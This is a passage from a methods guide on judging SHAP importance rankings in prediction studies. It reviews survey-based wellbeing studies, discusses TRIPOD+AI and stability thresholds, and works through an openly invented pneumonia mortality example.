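### Rankings from social surveys

Social surveys usually have more respondents than clinical studies have patients, which reduces chance variation but does nothing about overlapping questions. *Fairness, health, and socioeconomic status as predictors of subjective wellbeing* used XGBoost to predict wellbeing among Chinese women and ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP value:

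| Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.140 |
| Mental health | 0.110 |
| Loneliness | 0.071 |
| Physical health | 0.061 |
| Current subjective socioeconomic status | 0.056 |
| Future subjective socioeconomic status | 0.049 |
| Relative subjective socioeconomic status | 0.047 |
| Subjective socioeconomic mobility | 0.040 |

The last four values add up to 0.192. If the four answers usually push a woman's prediction in the same direction, subjective status as a group would rank above fairness. To check this, the researchers would have to add the four SHAP values for each respondent before averaging across respondents. The ranking of single questions therefore only weakly supports the claim that fairness matters most. Educational attainment had a value of only 0.013, but how women see their own status may mediate part of its relationship with wellbeing.

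*Predicting and explaining life satisfaction among older adults using tree-based ensemble models* also has this problem, because it interprets questions about confidence with digital technology separately although they measure the same construct.

*Predicting Depressive Symptoms From Cross‐Sectional and Longitudinal Data* reports the best-documented accuracy. It fitted XGBoost alongside a multiple linear regression, and XGBoost explained 59.8% of the variance in depressive symptoms among held-out respondents, or 59.7% after adjusting for the number of predictors. This small gap implies roughly 450 held-out respondents per predictor. The study ranked the predictors by marginal SHAP values for the same respondents, and it names the SHAP setting it used, so readers can tell what the bars mean.

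Agreement between boosting programs is a weaker check than it seems, because they all boost trees and can share the same biases. In *Using Machine Learning to Analyze the Predictors of Life Satisfaction*, three programs had the same top three predictors (depression, psychological inflexibility and marital status), but the order changed below that. Their $R^2$ values were 0.25, 0.28 and 0.62, and such a large gap between similar models needs an explanation before anyone relies on their agreement.

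Survey predictors can overlap with the outcome as well as with one another. *Machine-Learning Prediction of Health-Related Quality of Life* used the 2022 Korea Health Panel to predict the EQ-5D index, a score calculated from people's answers about their own health. Subjective health ranked first among held-out respondents, ahead of age, walking time, need for care and household income. A person's mood on the day of an interview can also affect their answers to both the predictor and outcome questions. Taking the predictors from one wave of a panel survey and the outcome from the next reduces this problem.

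### What TRIPOD+AI asks for, and which thresholds are conventions

The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models does not cover SHAP rankings. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items for models that use regression or machine learning. Several of them matter for a ranking, because they ask researchers to:

- explain how they chose the predictors, and when and how they measured them
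- justify the sample size and describe the handling of missing data
- describe the tuning and internal validation, and any differences between clusters such as hospitals
- give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis
- report performance with confidence intervals, and say whether the code and data are available

The checklist does not require papers to report SHAP values, the rule for absent predictors or the stability of a ranking. A paper can therefore satisfy every item and still present a bar chart from a single model fit. Collins and colleagues describe the items as minimum reporting recommendations, not as a test of quality.

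Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, propose a stability test, such as repeating the SHAP analysis over 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds. They do not say that the model must be retrained for each repetition, so recalculating SHAP values for a single trained model would also fit their wording. They would also reject a model whose top-ranked predictors lack a plausible mechanism. This rule suits causal questions, but in forecasting it could exclude useful proxies and favour rankings that confirm what clinicians already believe.

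Zhang, Xu and Smith set no numerical limit for instability, and the limits in other papers are conventions. Coppola and colleagues called a predictor stable if it ranked in the top ten in at least 90% of samples, its importance had a coefficient of variation below 30%, and its effect had the same direction in at least 85% of samples. Wallsberger and colleagues used a published stability score, calling values below 0.40 poor and those above 0.75 excellent. The 5% significance level, the 10% flip rate and the rule of 10 to 15 events per predictor are also conventions.

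Such limits depend on the setting. For example, a place in the top ten means little when there are only 12 predictors, but much more when there are 500. Researchers should choose their limits before looking at the ranking, and report the frequencies so that readers can apply their own limits.

### A procedure with an invented example

The following steps use an invented study of 6,000 adults admitted to 30 hospitals with pneumonia, of whom 600 died within 90 days. A second region has data on 3,000 patients in 15 other hospitals, of whom 300 died. In a social survey, schools or sampling areas would replace the hospitals, a later wave could replace the second region, and both the training and the averages would use the survey weights.

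1. **State the question.** The researchers want to know which measurements of the patient's condition in the first 24 hours carry information about death within 90 days. They do not ask which treatments would prevent deaths. They drop a column that records whether a doctor ordered a lactate test, because it describes the doctor's suspicion. This leaves 12 predictors and 50 deaths per predictor. They choose marginal SHAP values on the log-odds scale.
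2. **Compare accuracy with a regression.** With whole hospitals held out, the AUC is 0.790 for boosted trees and 0.781 for a logistic regression with splines. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.001 to 0.017. The trees are slightly better, so their ranking is worth reporting. If the regression had predicted as well, the researchers could have reported its curves instead.
3. **Map the correlated groups.** Creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.78 and both reflect kidney function, so they become one group. No other correlation exceeds 0.4. The ranking will have 11 entries. The researchers decide this before they see any SHAP values.
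4. **Refit by resampling whole clusters.** The program draws 30 hospitals with replacement and keeps all the patients of each one. It does this 200 times and trains five models with different seeds on each sample, with row and column subsampling switched on. It imputes missing values anew each time, using only the hospitals in the sample.
5. **Compute held-out attributions.** Each sample leaves out about 11 hospitals, whose patients supply the SHAP values. Within each patient, the program adds the values for creatinine and urea and averages the signed values over the five seeds. It then takes absolute values and averages over patients. A separate run with shuffled copies of the columns shows that sex and smoking do not outrank noise.
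6. **Test the differences.** The standard deviation of each difference over the 200 samples serves as its standard error. It is slightly too large, because each average covers 11 hospitals instead of 30, so the test is cautious. The researchers compare all 55 pairs of entries and apply Holm's correction. Among the top five, only two pairs remain tied: kidney function with respiratory rate, and albumin with blood pressure.
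7. **Repeat with another type of model.** The researchers run steps 4 to 6 again with the spline regression. Both tied pairs change order, and everything else in the top five stays the same.
8. **Validate on another site or wave.** In the second region, the original model has an AUC of 0.765. The researchers also train new models there, and albumin drops to ninth place. Doctors in that region measured it in only 35% of patients, which may be why.

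The top five entries come out as follows:

| Entry | Mean absolute SHAP value (log-odds) | Lead over the next entry | Standard error of the lead | Rank in the regression | Rank in the second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Kidney function | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3 | 2 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2 | 3 |
| Albumin | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 5 | 9 |
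| Systolic blood pressure | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |

The methods section should give the kind of SHAP value, the output scale, the background data, the rows averaged, the groups, and the number of hospital samples and seeds. The results section could then print this sentence:

> Age contributed most to the predicted risk of death within 90 days, followed by kidney function and respiratory rate, whose order we could not determine. This result held when we resampled hospitals, used a spline regression and refitted the model in a second region. Albumin ranked high in the first region but not in the second. The ranking does not show that changing any of these measurements would change the risk.
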